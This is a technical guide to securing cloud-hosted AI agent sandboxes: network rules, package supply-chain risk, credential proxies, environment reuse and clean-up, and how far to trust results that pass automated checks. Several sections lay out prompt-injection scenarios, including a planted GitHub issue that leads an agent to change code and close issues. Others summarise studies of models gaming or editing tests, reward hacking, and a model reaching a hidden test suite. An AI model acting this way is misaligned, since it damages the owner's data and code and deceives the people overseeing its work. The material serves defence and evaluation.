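Search and page-fetching tools that run on the provider's servers bypass the sandbox's proxy. They also bypass the customer's firewall when the customer hosts the sandbox. These tools can bring in planted instructions and leak data through the search terms or web address in a request.

According to Anthropic's documentation on June 7, 2026, the network setting didn't affect its search and fetch tools. By November 24, the `allowed_hosts` list in limited mode also applied to both tools. If the list is empty, the agent can't get search results or fetch pages. Allowing packages doesn't open any sites to these tools.

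The new rule closes the gap but has a side effect. A customer who adds a news site so that the agent can read it also lets code in the sandbox send data there. If a task involves both reading widely and handling private files, using a separate agent for each may be safer.

Google gives its agent search and page fetching by default. It describes its network rules as applying to the environment's outbound traffic and doesn't mention these tools. Google's example request for a job with the network disabled instructs the agent to analyse only local files, but doesn't remove the two tools. Until Google states that the network setting covers them, customers can't safely assume that it does. The same uncertainty applies to Agent Platform, which uses the same Antigravity software.

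On OpenAI's platform, web search is a separate tool that the developer has to add to the request. OpenAI provides filters for it and a control over live access. The shell guide doesn't describe the container's allowlist as covering web search, so the developer should set both the allowlist and the web search controls.

| Platform | Does the sandbox's network setting cover search and page fetching? | How to restrict them |
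|---|---|---|
| Claude Managed Agents, limited mode | Yes (Nov 24) | List the permitted sites in `allowed_hosts` |
| Claude Managed Agents, unrestricted or self-hosted | No (Nov 24) | Set permitted or blocked domains on each tool |
| Gemini API | Not stated in the network rules (Oct 30) | Request only the tools the job needs |
| OpenAI hosted shell | Not stated in the shell guide (May 30) | Leave web search out, or set its own filters |

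### Packages bring in code from strangers

Network rules mostly address data leaving the sandbox, but every package the agent installs also brings in new code. An allowlist that permits PyPI permits every package on it, including any malicious ones the registry hasn't yet removed.

Some packages run code during installation, so checking them afterward may be too late. A Python package distributed as source code can run its own build program, and packages for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript, can include installation scripts. Installing a wheel, Python's prebuilt package format, runs none of the package's code, but that code still runs when a script imports the package.

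Installing packages before `orders.csv` arrives in the sandbox at least protects the file from code that runs only at installation.

Software that screens the agent's commands can catch some bad installations. Google lets customers add hooks, which are scripts that run whenever the agent uses certain tools, and a hook could reject any package that isn't on an approved list. But NVIDIA's team warns that such checks can't track what happens once a command starts another program. If the agent writes a script that runs the installer, a hook that inspects only the agent's own command could miss the installation. Restricting which package registry the sandbox can reach is harder to get around.

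### Invented package names

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models didn't exist, and the figure for openly available models was 21.7%. At the lower rate, about one in twenty packages an agent requested wouldn't exist.

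The invented names are partly predictable. When the researchers reran prompts that had produced invented names, 43% of the names came back in all ten runs. An attacker can look for such names and publish malicious code under one of them. In 2024, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security tested this risk by publishing an empty, harmless package under a name that models often invented. It was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. The downloads don't prove that models recommended the package, but they show that a package with an invented name can spread widely.

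The rates describe models from 2024 that wrote code without running it. Newer models may invent fewer package names, and an agent in an execute-and-check loop gets an error if a package doesn't exist and can try another. The loop doesn't help if an attacker has registered the invented name, because the installation succeeds with exit code 0, and the agent sees no error and uses the attacker's package.

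### Pinned versions, private mirrors and prebuilt images

Pinning means asking for an exact version of a package, as in `sqlalchemy==2.0.30`. It protects against malicious versions released later. Anthropic supports pinning but doesn't require it, and one of its examples lists pandas, numpy and scikit-learn without versions. According to its June documentation, Anthropic installs the latest version of any unpinned package, so two sessions a week apart could run different code.

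Pinning one package doesn't necessarily fix the versions of the other packages it depends on. A lock file fixes them all by listing the exact version of each. It can also include a hash for each file, a short code calculated from the contents, so that the installer rejects a file that has changed. Pinning can't make a bad version safe, and it keeps old flaws in place until somebody updates the list.

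A private mirror is a package server that the customer controls. If it holds only packages the customer has approved, a request for an invented name fails. But many mirrors automatically fetch missing packages from the public registry, so they would deliver a malicious package with an invented name almost as readily as PyPI would. A mirror limited to approved packages takes more staff time to run, and agents have to wait whenever they need a package that hasn't been approved yet.

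A mirror is also a permitted service with its own connections, so GitLab's four remedies apply to it. For a hosted sandbox, the company must make the mirror reachable from the provider's network, which may expose it to the internet. A mirror suits a self-hosted sandbox better, because both can be on the same private network.

A prebuilt image already contains all the packages, so the agent installs nothing and the customer can close the network. Someone has to rebuild the image when a package needs a security update. More packages also add risk. BeyondTrust counted more than 270 third-party dependencies in AgentCore's interpreter and pointed out that a compromised one could act as soon as a script imported it. An image built for the analyst could contain far fewer.

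| Choice | What the agent can do | What it costs | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard image, no network | Work on supplied files with the provider's packages | No live data; a missing package can stop the job | Open name lookups or search tools |
| Prebuilt image, no network | The same, with packages the customer chose | Building and updating the image | A malicious or outdated package in the image |
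| Private mirror with approved packages | Install any approved package | Staff time, and delays for new packages | Flaws in the mirror and its own connections |
| Allowlist with a public registry | Install any public package | Failures when the agent needs an unlisted site | Malicious or invented packages; uploads to listed sites |
| Unrestricted network | Use almost any public site or package | No loss of function | Data can go almost anywhere |

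On Google's platform, the analyst can get most of the benefit of a prebuilt image with two calls. The first, made before the sales file is in the sandbox, creates an environment that can reach only the two PyPI hosts, and the agent installs a pinned version of `seaborn` there. The second reuses the environment with the network disabled and requests only the code execution tool, so that the agent can't search the web. Google states that new network rules fully replace the old ones while installed packages and files remain. Its example changes access tokens rather than disabling the network, so the analyst should confirm that the network is closed before uploading anything.

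The analyst then uploads `orders.csv` and a file of exchange rates downloaded beforehand. This takes a few extra minutes, and the agent can't fetch a newer rate or a forgotten package. If `seaborn` were malicious, it could still read the orders and falsify the chart, but it would have no web connection for sending out the buyers' names.

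## Supplying data and credentials, and clearing up afterwards

Before uploading `orders.csv`, the analyst can remove the columns the report doesn't need. A chart of monthly revenue needs dates and amounts, but not names, email addresses or buyers' comments. Without those columns, a leak would expose sales figures but not buyers' identities, and the file would no longer contain text written by strangers, which could include injected instructions.

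Google can copy files into a sandbox from a code repository (up to 500 MB) or from its cloud storage (up to 2 GB). It also accepts short texts in the request itself and direct uploads to an existing sandbox. The agent works on copies, so a faulty script can't damage the originals unless the agent has a credential that lets it write to them. For a large upload sent in pieces, Google issues a web address that works without the customer's API key. The customer should keep that address out of logs, since anyone who has it may be able to tamper with the upload.

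Credentials need more care than files, because a stolen key may open other systems long after the job has ended.

### Four ways to give an agent access

Suppose the report also needs product names from an online catalogue that requires a key. The retailer can give the agent access in four ways:

| Method | What code in the sandbox can read | What it can do | What an attacker could take away |
|---|---|---|---|
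| Secret in a file or variable | The secret | Anything the secret permits | A key that works elsewhere until someone revokes it |
| Placeholder that the egress proxy replaces | A meaningless string | Anything the secret permits, at approved hosts | Data, but normally not the key |
| Header that the egress proxy adds | No part of the secret | Anything the secret permits, at the chosen hosts | Data, but normally not the key |
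| Short-lived token limited to named data | The token, unless a proxy hides it | Only what the token permits, on the named data | A token with narrow access that soon expires |

The first three methods differ in where the secret is kept. The fourth limits what the secret can do, so a customer can combine it with either proxy method.

In Google's format, a configuration might look like this:

```
"env": {
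  "REPORT_CURRENCY": "EUR",
  "CATALOGUE_KEY": {"credential": "catalogue-read-only"}
},
"network": {
  "allowlist": [
    {"domain": "catalogue.example"},
    {"domain": "api.github.com", "credential": "issues-read-only"}
  ]
}
```

`REPORT_CURRENCY` is a literal value. Google writes such values into the container as plain text, where every program the agent starts, including a malicious package, can read them. This is harmless for a currency but would expose a key. If the agent printed its settings to diagnose an error, the key would also end up with the model and in the session's records. OpenAI points out that storing the key in a secrets manager doesn't help if the customer then copies it into the environment.

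Sometimes the sandbox has to contain a readable key. When a customer hosts the sandbox for OpenAI's Agents API, the program that connects the sandbox to OpenAI needs a key, and the agent's code can read it. To limit the damage, OpenAI makes this key valid only for connecting environments and tells customers to keep their main API key outside the sandbox.

### Placeholders

`CATALOGUE_KEY` holds a placeholder. The agent's script reads the variable as usual and puts the placeholder in its request to the catalogue. The egress proxy recognises the placeholder, checks that the destination is one of the credential's trusted domains, and inserts the real key. If the script sends the placeholder to a server outside those domains, that server receives only the placeholder, which is useless as a key.

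Anthropic stores credentials in vaults, and its environment variables work in much the same way. According to Anthropic, most command-line tools that send their key in a web request work with a placeholder. A program that calculates with the key, such as to sign a request, would presumably fail because it has only the placeholder.

Anthropic's *Credentials* describes two ways to control which hosts can receive the real key in place of the placeholder. The customer can list up to 16 hosts, or let the proxy insert the key for any host the environment's network rules permit. The API leaves the network unrestricted by default, and under that default the second option lets any server receive the real key. The customer should therefore list the hosts for each credential.

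The other setting determines whether the proxy replaces placeholders in a request's headers, its body or both. The body carries content, so if the proxy replaces placeholders there, a key could end up in a comment or document that the receiving service stores and shows to others. Login details usually go in the headers, so it is safer to replace placeholders only in the headers unless the service requires the key in the body.

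In OpenAI's hosted shell, the equivalent feature is called `domain_secrets`. OpenAI's example sends a test key to a public website that replies with the headers it received, so an unfiltered reply would bring the key back into the sandbox. OpenAI says that raw secrets don't appear in any text the model sees, but its shell guide doesn't explain how such a reply is handled. Permit.io's *Credentials & Connections* describes a proxy that removes secrets from replies. That proxy stores credentials unencrypted unless the operator turns on an extra feature, so a customer who runs a proxy also has to secure its storage.

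### Headers added by the proxy

For `api.github.com`, the configuration above gives the sandbox no variable. The proxy adds the login header to every request to that host, so any program in the sandbox can make authenticated requests to it without being given a token.

In Google's version of this method, the customer can either store a credential once and refer to it by name, or write a header directly into the network rules for a single call. A stored credential is easier to replace, and one type renews its access token automatically during a long job. If a rule uses both to set the same header, the one written directly takes precedence. A developer who replaces a leaked key in the stored credential should therefore check that no rule still contains the old key.

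Anthropic's and OpenAI's vaults also support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Both can tie a credential to one MCP server's address, as OpenAI's example does with a GitHub token. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains that the platform adds the credential's token when the agent connects to that address.

Anthropic's page, as it stood in June, also warns that anyone with an API key for a workspace can use that workspace's vaults in a new session, so naming a vault "Alice" doesn't reserve it for Alice. If a session has several agents, any agent set up to connect to the matching server can use the vault's credentials. Splitting a risky job between two agents therefore doesn't separate their access unless they run in different sessions or connect to different servers.

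### Tokens limited in scope and time

Google Cloud's Agent Platform gives an environment access tokens that work only for the storage folders and skills named in the agent's configuration. If the analyst attaches a folder with last quarter's orders, a script can't use those tokens to open the payroll folder, even if both folders belong to the same project.

A short-lived token can still carry broad permissions. One of Google's examples for the Gemini API generates a temporary token with the developer's own command-line tool. Such a token normally has the permissions of whoever is logged in, which may cover far more than one folder. Anyone who stole it could use all of those permissions until it expired.

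Podala Narasimha's paper on securing agents adds a limit based on the person making the request. A gateway between the agent and its tools exchanges that person's token for a narrower one that identifies both the person and the agent. Podala Narasimha wants each tool to allow only what both are permitted to do. Otherwise, an employee who can't open the payroll folder could ask an agent with wider access to read it for them.

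### Summarising issues with a token that can write

In *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token*, Schmid (2026) gives Google's agent access to GitHub through the proxy. GitHub's command-line tool won't start without a token, so a small wrapper script supplies a fake one, which the proxy replaces with the real token in outgoing requests. Schmid recommends a token restricted to selected repositories, with permission to read and write code, issues and pull requests (proposed changes to the code).

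Suppose the retailer uses this setup for an agent that summarises the week's issues, which are bug reports and requests that people post on a project's page. In a public project, anyone can post one. One issue contains an instruction to change a file in the code and close the other issues. The attack then needs only four steps:

1. The agent fetches the issues, and the planted instruction reaches the model as part of the text.
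2. The model follows the instruction and proposes commands that change the file and close the issues.
3. The sandbox sends the requests to GitHub, which is on the allowlist, and the proxy adds the real token.
4. GitHub receives a valid token with write permission and makes the changes.

The attacker never sees the token and doesn't need to, because the agent uses it when it follows the injected instruction. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. GitHub's records would attribute the changes to the token's owner, because GitHub can't distinguish the requests that came from an injected instruction.

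The job only requires reading, so the retailer can replace the token with one that can read issues but has no other access to the repository's contents. The agent may still follow the instruction and propose the same commands, but GitHub rejects them. The table compares three versions of the setup. The last two assume that the proxy sends the token only to GitHub.

| What the injected instruction asks for | Write token in a variable | Write token behind the proxy | Read-only token behind the proxy |
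|---|---|---|---|
| Send the token to the attacker | Succeeds if the network allows it | Fails | Fails |
| Change code or close issues | Succeeds | Succeeds | GitHub refuses |
| Publish private text the token can read | Succeeds | Succeeds, for example through a public comment | Needs another way out of the sandbox |
| Leave a serious bug out of the summary | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Unlike the first setup, the second prevents theft of the token, but only the read-only token prevents the unwanted changes. None of the setups prevents a false summary.

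The third row also depends on the network rules. Schmid's allowlist includes `*`, so an agent with a read-only token could still send private text to any server. He notes that developers can replace it with specific domains, and the retailer should do so.

If the agent has to publish its summary, it can return the text to the retailer's own software, which posts it to one fixed page using a separate write token. An injected instruction might then corrupt the summary, but it couldn't redirect the text or change any code. For code changes, Podala Narasimha prefers pull requests, which a person can review and reverse.

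Podala Narasimha also cites a rule of thumb from Willison and Meta that serious harm usually happens only when a session combines untrusted input, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to communicate externally or change something. The issue agent has to read untrusted input, but a read-only token and a short allowlist remove most of its ability to send data out or change anything.

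### How often injections succeed

How much these limits matter depends partly on how often models follow injected instructions. Debenedetti, Zhang, Balunović and colleagues (2024) measured this in *AgentDojo*, a set of simulated workplaces with email, banking, travel and chat tools. They combined 97 ordinary tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases, and hid instructions in the data the tools returned. They counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's goal.

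With no added defence, the strongest general attack tested succeeded against GPT-4o in about 58% of cases. A separate detector that screened the tools' output cut this to about 8%, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks. Another defence had the model choose the tools it needed before it read any untrusted data, and blocked the rest. This cut the rate to under 8% without the same drop in completed tasks. Like the read-only token, it removes abilities that the task doesn't require, so neither can stop an attack that needs only the abilities that remain. In 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack.

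These attacks weren't tailored to each defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The adapted attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who can study it.

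Newer models resist attacks better in some settings. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reports that an automated attacker failed in every coding scenario, even with 200 attempts at each. When the model operated a computer through its screen, single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of those scenarios without the additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. Some scenarios must have been much harder than others, because 200 independent attempts with a 17.8% chance each would almost certainly have broken every scenario.

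Anthropic tested its own model, which more capable models have since replaced. The coding result is encouraging for hosted coding agents, but it covers only the scenarios and the attacker in that test. In a public project, an attacker can post new issues every week with almost no effort, so even a low success rate per attempt may be too high if the agent holds a token that can change code.

Another approach tries to prevent harm even when the model is fooled. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, in which one model writes a plan from the user's request alone. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted data. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks actions that break the rules. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. It controls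 how the agent uses its tools but doesn't check whether a summary is true, so the last row of the table would stay the same.

### What a saved environment keeps

Google stops a Gemini API environment after 15 minutes without activity and saves a snapshot of it. The snapshot keeps the files, installed packages and copied repositories, and a request with the environment's ID restores them. Google doesn't promise that running programs will survive, so an agent that started a database may have to start it again.

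Google keeps the stopped environment for seven days after its last activity, and each use restarts the period. A weekly job that starts every Monday at nine and takes ten minutes leaves the environment idle for ten minutes less than seven days, so the buyers' data could stay there for years although nobody decided to keep it. If one run starts half an hour late, the environment will have expired and the request will fail with a 404 error. A job that needs its files every week should keep them in proper storage, and any other job should delete its environment after each run.

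Reusing an environment can preserve access as well as files. In Schmid's example, later calls with the same environment ID inherit the rules that add the GitHub token, so a developer who reuses that environment for an unrelated task gives the new task access to GitHub without putting a credential in the request.

Agent Platform lets several agents share one environment, which is convenient when one agent prepares data and another draws charts. However, if an injected instruction misleads the first agent, the second may run files the first left behind, even though the second never read any untrusted text.

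### How one session can affect the next

Suppose the analyst keeps one environment for the quarterly report, including `report.py`, the script from the first run. This time the buyers' comments stay in the file.

1. In April, the network is closed. An injected comment leads the agent to add a few lines to `report.py` that try to send the orders to an outside address. The attempt fails, and the analyst receives a correct-looking report.
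2. In July, the analyst starts a new conversation in the same environment and uploads a new file with the comments removed. This time the network is open so that the agent can fetch exchange rates.
3. The agent finds `report.py`, sees that it does the job and runs it. The added lines send the new orders to the attacker.

The environment would survive from April to July only if other jobs used it at least once a week. Each session looks safe on its own, because the April session had no network access and the July session had no untrusted text. But the saved script carried the influence of April's untrusted text into a session with network access. Anyone assessing a reused environment has to consider everything read in it and every permission it has had since it was created.

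Files that guide the agent are a particular risk because, if the agent can alter them, one injected instruction could influence every later session. In Schmid's example, the sandbox has a file called `AGENTS.md` that contains the agent's standing instructions. Google's hooks, the scripts that can check an agent's tool use, are also in the sandbox. The customer can keep the original files elsewhere and restore them before each run.

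Leftover files can contaminate results even without an attacker. If April's orders are still in the folder and the script adds up every file in it, July's revenue will include both quarters. By default, Google rejects an upload that would replace an existing file, which at least alerts an analyst who reuses a file name.

### Fresh, reused and forked environments

A forked environment is a copy of a prepared one, and later changes to the copy don't affect the original. On the Gemini API, a customer can define an agent with a base environment, which the platform copies when a new job starts. Schmid's base contains only the wrapper script and the instructions, so each copy has to install GitHub's tool again.

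| | Fresh | Reused | Forked |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it contains at the start | The standard software and the files the customer supplies | Everything earlier sessions left, and possibly their network rules | The prepared files and settings |
| Can an earlier session affect it? | Only through outside storage, such as a repository or shared notes | Yes | Only if the earlier session changed the prepared version |
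| Main cost | Installing packages each time | Checking or trusting old files | Keeping the prepared version up to date |
| Suitable use | Untrusted input, or a different customer's data | Continuing one job | Repeated jobs that need the same tools |

In OpenAI's Agents API, as on Anthropic's platform, each session has a separate workspace. Customers can save a template for later sessions, but OpenAI says templates save the configuration, not a running workspace. A session's own settings can't widen the template's network policy, so a developer can't use them to open the network for a single job.

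A customer can also make a rough fork on Google's platform by downloading a folder from one environment and unpacking it in another. Any contamination in the folder is copied too, so the customer should make the copy before the first environment reads untrusted data.

For the quarterly report, a forked environment with the charting package and a reviewed copy of `report.py` would be a good choice. If the retailer doesn't want to maintain one, a fresh environment takes only a few minutes to set up each quarter.

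### Deleting everything after a job

Deleting the sandbox alone leaves several other copies of the data and credentials. A full clean-up takes seven steps:

1. **Save the results.** Download the report and chart. Leave scripts behind unless somebody will review them before the next run. If anything suggests an injection, save the altered files as evidence too.
2. **Stop the work.** Cancel background runs and scheduled jobs. Otherwise a schedule could create a new session after the clean-up.
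3. **Revoke the credentials.** Revoke any token made for this job at the service that issued it, such as GitHub. Deleting it from a vault only stops the platform from using it, while a stolen copy would still work. Anthropic passes the deletion of a vault credential on to running sessions without a restart.
4. **Delete the sandbox.** Google and OpenAI both provide an API call for this, so there is no need to wait for the environment to expire. With a self-hosted sandbox, the customer has to shut down the machine and delete its disk.
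5. **Delete the session and the agent's definition.** The transcript may contain rows of the sales file that the agent printed. Schmid's reusable agent has the GitHub token written into its definition, which deleting the sandbox doesn't remove. On Agent Platform, Google Cloud keeps agent configurations until the customer explicitly deletes them.
6. **Delete the other copies.** Check the storage folder that supplied the orders, files uploaded separately to the platform, shared notes and downloads on the analyst's laptop.
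7. **Confirm the result.** List the remaining environments and request the old one by its ID, which should produce an error.

Self-hosted sandboxes make steps 4 and 5 easy to confuse. OpenAI's *Sandbox lifecycle* notes that an agent session can outlive its environment. A machine can also outlive its session. Runloop, which rents sandboxes, warns that deleting an OpenAI session doesn't shut down the machine it used, and advises customers to look for leftover machines after any interrupted run. The clean-up code should run even when the job fails, and a separate daily check can find machines that have no active session.

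## Deciding how far to trust a result that passed its check

When the analyst's agent reports that its script works, it may mean that the code ran, passed its check, or does what the analyst wanted. The execute-and-check loop can establish the first two, but it can establish the third only if the check tests for what the analyst wanted.

Suppose the retailer took 100,000 euros in payments in June and refunded 8,000. The sales file records refunds as positive amounts, with the word "refund" in another column. The script adds up every amount, reports revenue of 108,000 euros instead of the correct 92,000, and exits with code 0. The check from the earlier trace adds up the same column directly from the file, so it also gets 108,000 and passes.

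Comparing the result with the June total in the retailer's accounts would have exposed the error, because that total doesn't depend on how the agent read the file.

Code can also pass a software project's tests without being acceptable to its maintainers. In March, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source projects. According to The Decoder, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 contributions. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

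The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and couldn't revise their work in response to a reviewer's comments, so METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. Maintainers also reject working code that is hard to maintain, so the share that malfunctioned was probably less than half.

### What repeated attempts do

Let *p* be the probability that an attempt is right. The check wrongly rejects a right answer at rate *r* and wrongly accepts a wrong answer at rate *a*. The probability that the check accepts an attempt is

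*A* = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

With *p* = 0.3, *r* = 0.05 and *a* = 0.1, one attempt produces an accepted right answer 28.5% of the time and an accepted wrong answer 7% of the time. The check rejects the other 64.5%, and the agent tries again. If the loop stops at the first acceptance or after *n* attempts, the probabilities are

accepted and right: *p*(1 − *r*) × [1 − (1 − *A*)<sup>*n*</sup>] / *A*

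accepted and wrong: (1 − *p*)*a* × [1 − (1 − *A*)<sup>*n*</sup>] / *A*

Allowing the agent up to five attempts multiplies both figures by about 2.5, raising accepted right answers to about 71% and accepted wrong answers to about 17.5%. In the remaining 11% of cases, the agent has no accepted answer to deliver.

Retrying until the tests pass doesn't change the proportion of accepted answers that are wrong. In the example, that proportion is 19.7% after one attempt or a hundred, so more computing can't push accuracy above 80.3%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives this ceiling, which is set by false acceptances, as the central objection to retrying. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves a general version of the formula.

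| Case | Right, up to five attempts | Wrong, up to five attempts | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 71% | 17.5% | 20% |
| A stricter check, *a* = 0.02 | 79% | 4% | 5% |
| A harder task, *p* = 0.05 | 18% | 36% | 67% |

The stricter check also delivers more right answers, because fewer wrong ones end the loop early. Reducing wrongful rejections helps much less, because another attempt can make up for a rejected right answer. If *r* fell to zero, the ceiling would rise only to 81.1%.

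An ordinary task can be just as hard for a weaker model. On two sets of programming problems, Stroebl and colleagues found that answers that passed the check were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. As a result, some weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by a stronger one, however many times they tried.

Whether to accept such odds depends on how much harm an error does. In the example, an accepted answer is about four times as likely to be right as wrong. If a wrong report does more than four times as much harm as a right one does good, the analyst is better off without the agent, unless somebody improves the check.

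### Why attempts aren't independent

The formula assumes that *p*, *r* and *a* stay the same on every attempt, whatever happened before. But tasks differ in difficulty, and the ones that need many attempts are mostly the hard ones.

Suppose half of a team's tasks are easy, with *p* = 0.55, and half are hard, with *p* = 0.05. The average is still 0.3, and an answer accepted on the first attempt is still wrong 20% of the time. But after four rejections, 94% of the unfinished tasks are hard ones, and an answer accepted on the fifth attempt is wrong 55% of the time. Within five attempts, the team accepts a right answer on only 54% of tasks, compared with 71% if every task had *p* = 0.3. The team should therefore record how many attempts each result took and review late successes more closely.

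Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer for 96% of them. Based on the measured success rates, the figure is 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. When Stroebl and colleagues penalized wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free.

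Attempts also affect each other when the model uses feedback from the check. An error message can help the model fix its program, which raises *p*. It can also reveal the answer the test requires, which may raise *a*. If *a* rose from 0.1 to 0.3 after the first rejection and *p* stayed the same, accepted wrong answers over five attempts would rise from 17.5% to 33%.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) offers some evidence of this kind of learning. In the study, models played series of text games that contained a way to cheat. They often needed several games, with wins and losses, before they first used it. Once a model had cheated, it was much more likely to cheat again in the same series. Two of the five models didn't cheat at all in this setup.

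### How often models game their tests

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions, so any solution that passed the tests had violated the instructions. On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when one expected value in the tests was wrong, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On short programming problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9% of the time.

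Letting the models submit several times and giving them feedback raised the average pass rate on the original project tasks from 80% to 83%. It also raised the cheating rate on the contradictory version of those tasks from 33% to 38%.

Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on short problems with contradictory tests, but only from 66% to 54% on the project tasks.

These rates don't describe ordinary work, where an honest solution can usually pass. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested models on tasks they could complete honestly and found exploits in 0% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had no recorded exploits and still completed 86.2% and 88.5% of the tasks, respectively.

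The problem persists in some newer models. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent was given a programming problem with one faulty test and told not to game it. Working alone, 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. When the instructions added that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, the rate was 94%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

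Based on two of these results, customers should avoid instructions that equate passing the tests with finishing the job, and should start a new conversation after a gamed result. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen none. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%.

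Test gaming also makes it hard to tell how capable a model is. In June, METR (2026) estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). The estimate depended on how METR scored attempts that exploited the test environment or broke a task's rules.

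| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, but it notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

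### Checks the agent can't change

The simplest remedy is to let the agent read the tests but not edit them. Zhong and colleagues found that this preserved honest performance and worked well against models that mostly cheated by changing tests, such as Claude Opus 4.1. Read-only access didn't stop models from writing solutions to fit the tests instead of the task.

Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but the models also solved fewer ordinary tasks. A compromise is to give the agent some tests as examples and keep others hidden for the final decision. The hidden tests need protection, because METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol obtaining information about a hidden test suite. The agent's program should receive only the test inputs, while a separate program holds the expected answers and compares them with the output.

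Even a read-only test can give a false result in the agent's own sandbox, because the agent may have changed the test software or an installed package. The check is more reliable if the customer copies only the finished program into a new sandbox, installs packages from its own list, and runs its original tests there. This second sandbox should have no network access and no credentials, because the agent's program is still untrusted. The program that records the verdict should run outside both sandboxes.

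Another remedy is to give the agent an acceptable way to stop. Zhong and colleagues let models flag a faulty task for a person instead of trying again. On the contradictory project tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Adding the option takes very little work, but somebody has to review the flagged tasks.

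### Google's hooks

Google's *Hooks* describes two kinds of hook that can run a check automatically during the loop. One runs before the agent executes code or uses a file, and can block the action and tell the model why. The other runs afterwards and can, for example, start unit tests or keep a log, but it can't block or undo anything. The analyst could use the second kind to test `report.py` after every change.

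The hooks' settings and scripts sit inside the sandbox, and Google warns that an agent able to write files or run shell commands can modify them. It describes hooks as guardrails and recommends loading the configuration from a read-only repository when customers need strict protection against tampering. The read-only repository protects the original configuration, but the customer should still confirm that the agent can't alter the copy in its sandbox.

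A hook can also send each action to a web service that allows or blocks it. The agent then can't reach the rules, but the setting that calls the service is still in the sandbox.

If a hook crashes, times out or returns an answer that Google's software doesn't recognise, the action goes ahead. Google chose this so that a broken script can't halt an application. The rule is sensible for scripts that tidy code but dangerous for those that protect customer records.

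Hooks can also miss actions. They don't cover customers' own functions or outside MCP tools. In the Java and Go versions of one of Google's examples, a hook meant to protect private files is set to run on a tool named `read_file`, but Google's list of tools calls it `view_file`, so under Google's matching rules the hook would never run. The Python version uses the right name, but it covers only that tool, and the agent can also read files with shell commands. Keeping private files out of the sandbox is safer than relying on a hook.

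Hooks are therefore useful for catching mistakes early, while a check outside the sandbox should decide whether to accept the result.

### A second model, a person or both

A second model can read the finished work and look for errors that the tests miss. When Zhong and colleagues had Claude models look for cheating, the models caught 86–89% of cases on short problems but only 42–65% on tasks with many files. The models missed some cheats because the agent had given a plausible excuse. A reviewer that receives the task and the changes, but not the agent's explanation, can't be misled by that excuse.

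Vaid's AI reviewer did much better, approving only 1 of 172 cheats, though the tasks were single programming problems. But after seeing a cheat in the shared record, nearly always labeled "rejected", 59 of 172 agents cheated themselves. Teams should therefore remove rejected solutions from the files that later agents read.

In the earlier example, suppose a reviewer catches half of the wrong answers that pass the tests and rejects 5% of the right ones. Over five attempts, accepted wrong answers fall from 17.5% to about 10%, and accepted right answers rise slightly to 74%. The important rate is the share of wrong answers the reviewer catches among those that have already passed the tests, because these are the most convincing errors.

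Adding model judges may help little if they make the same mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark were accepted by at least six of eight model judges. A majority vote lowers the ceiling when it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. That happened on this benchmark but not on a set of science questions.

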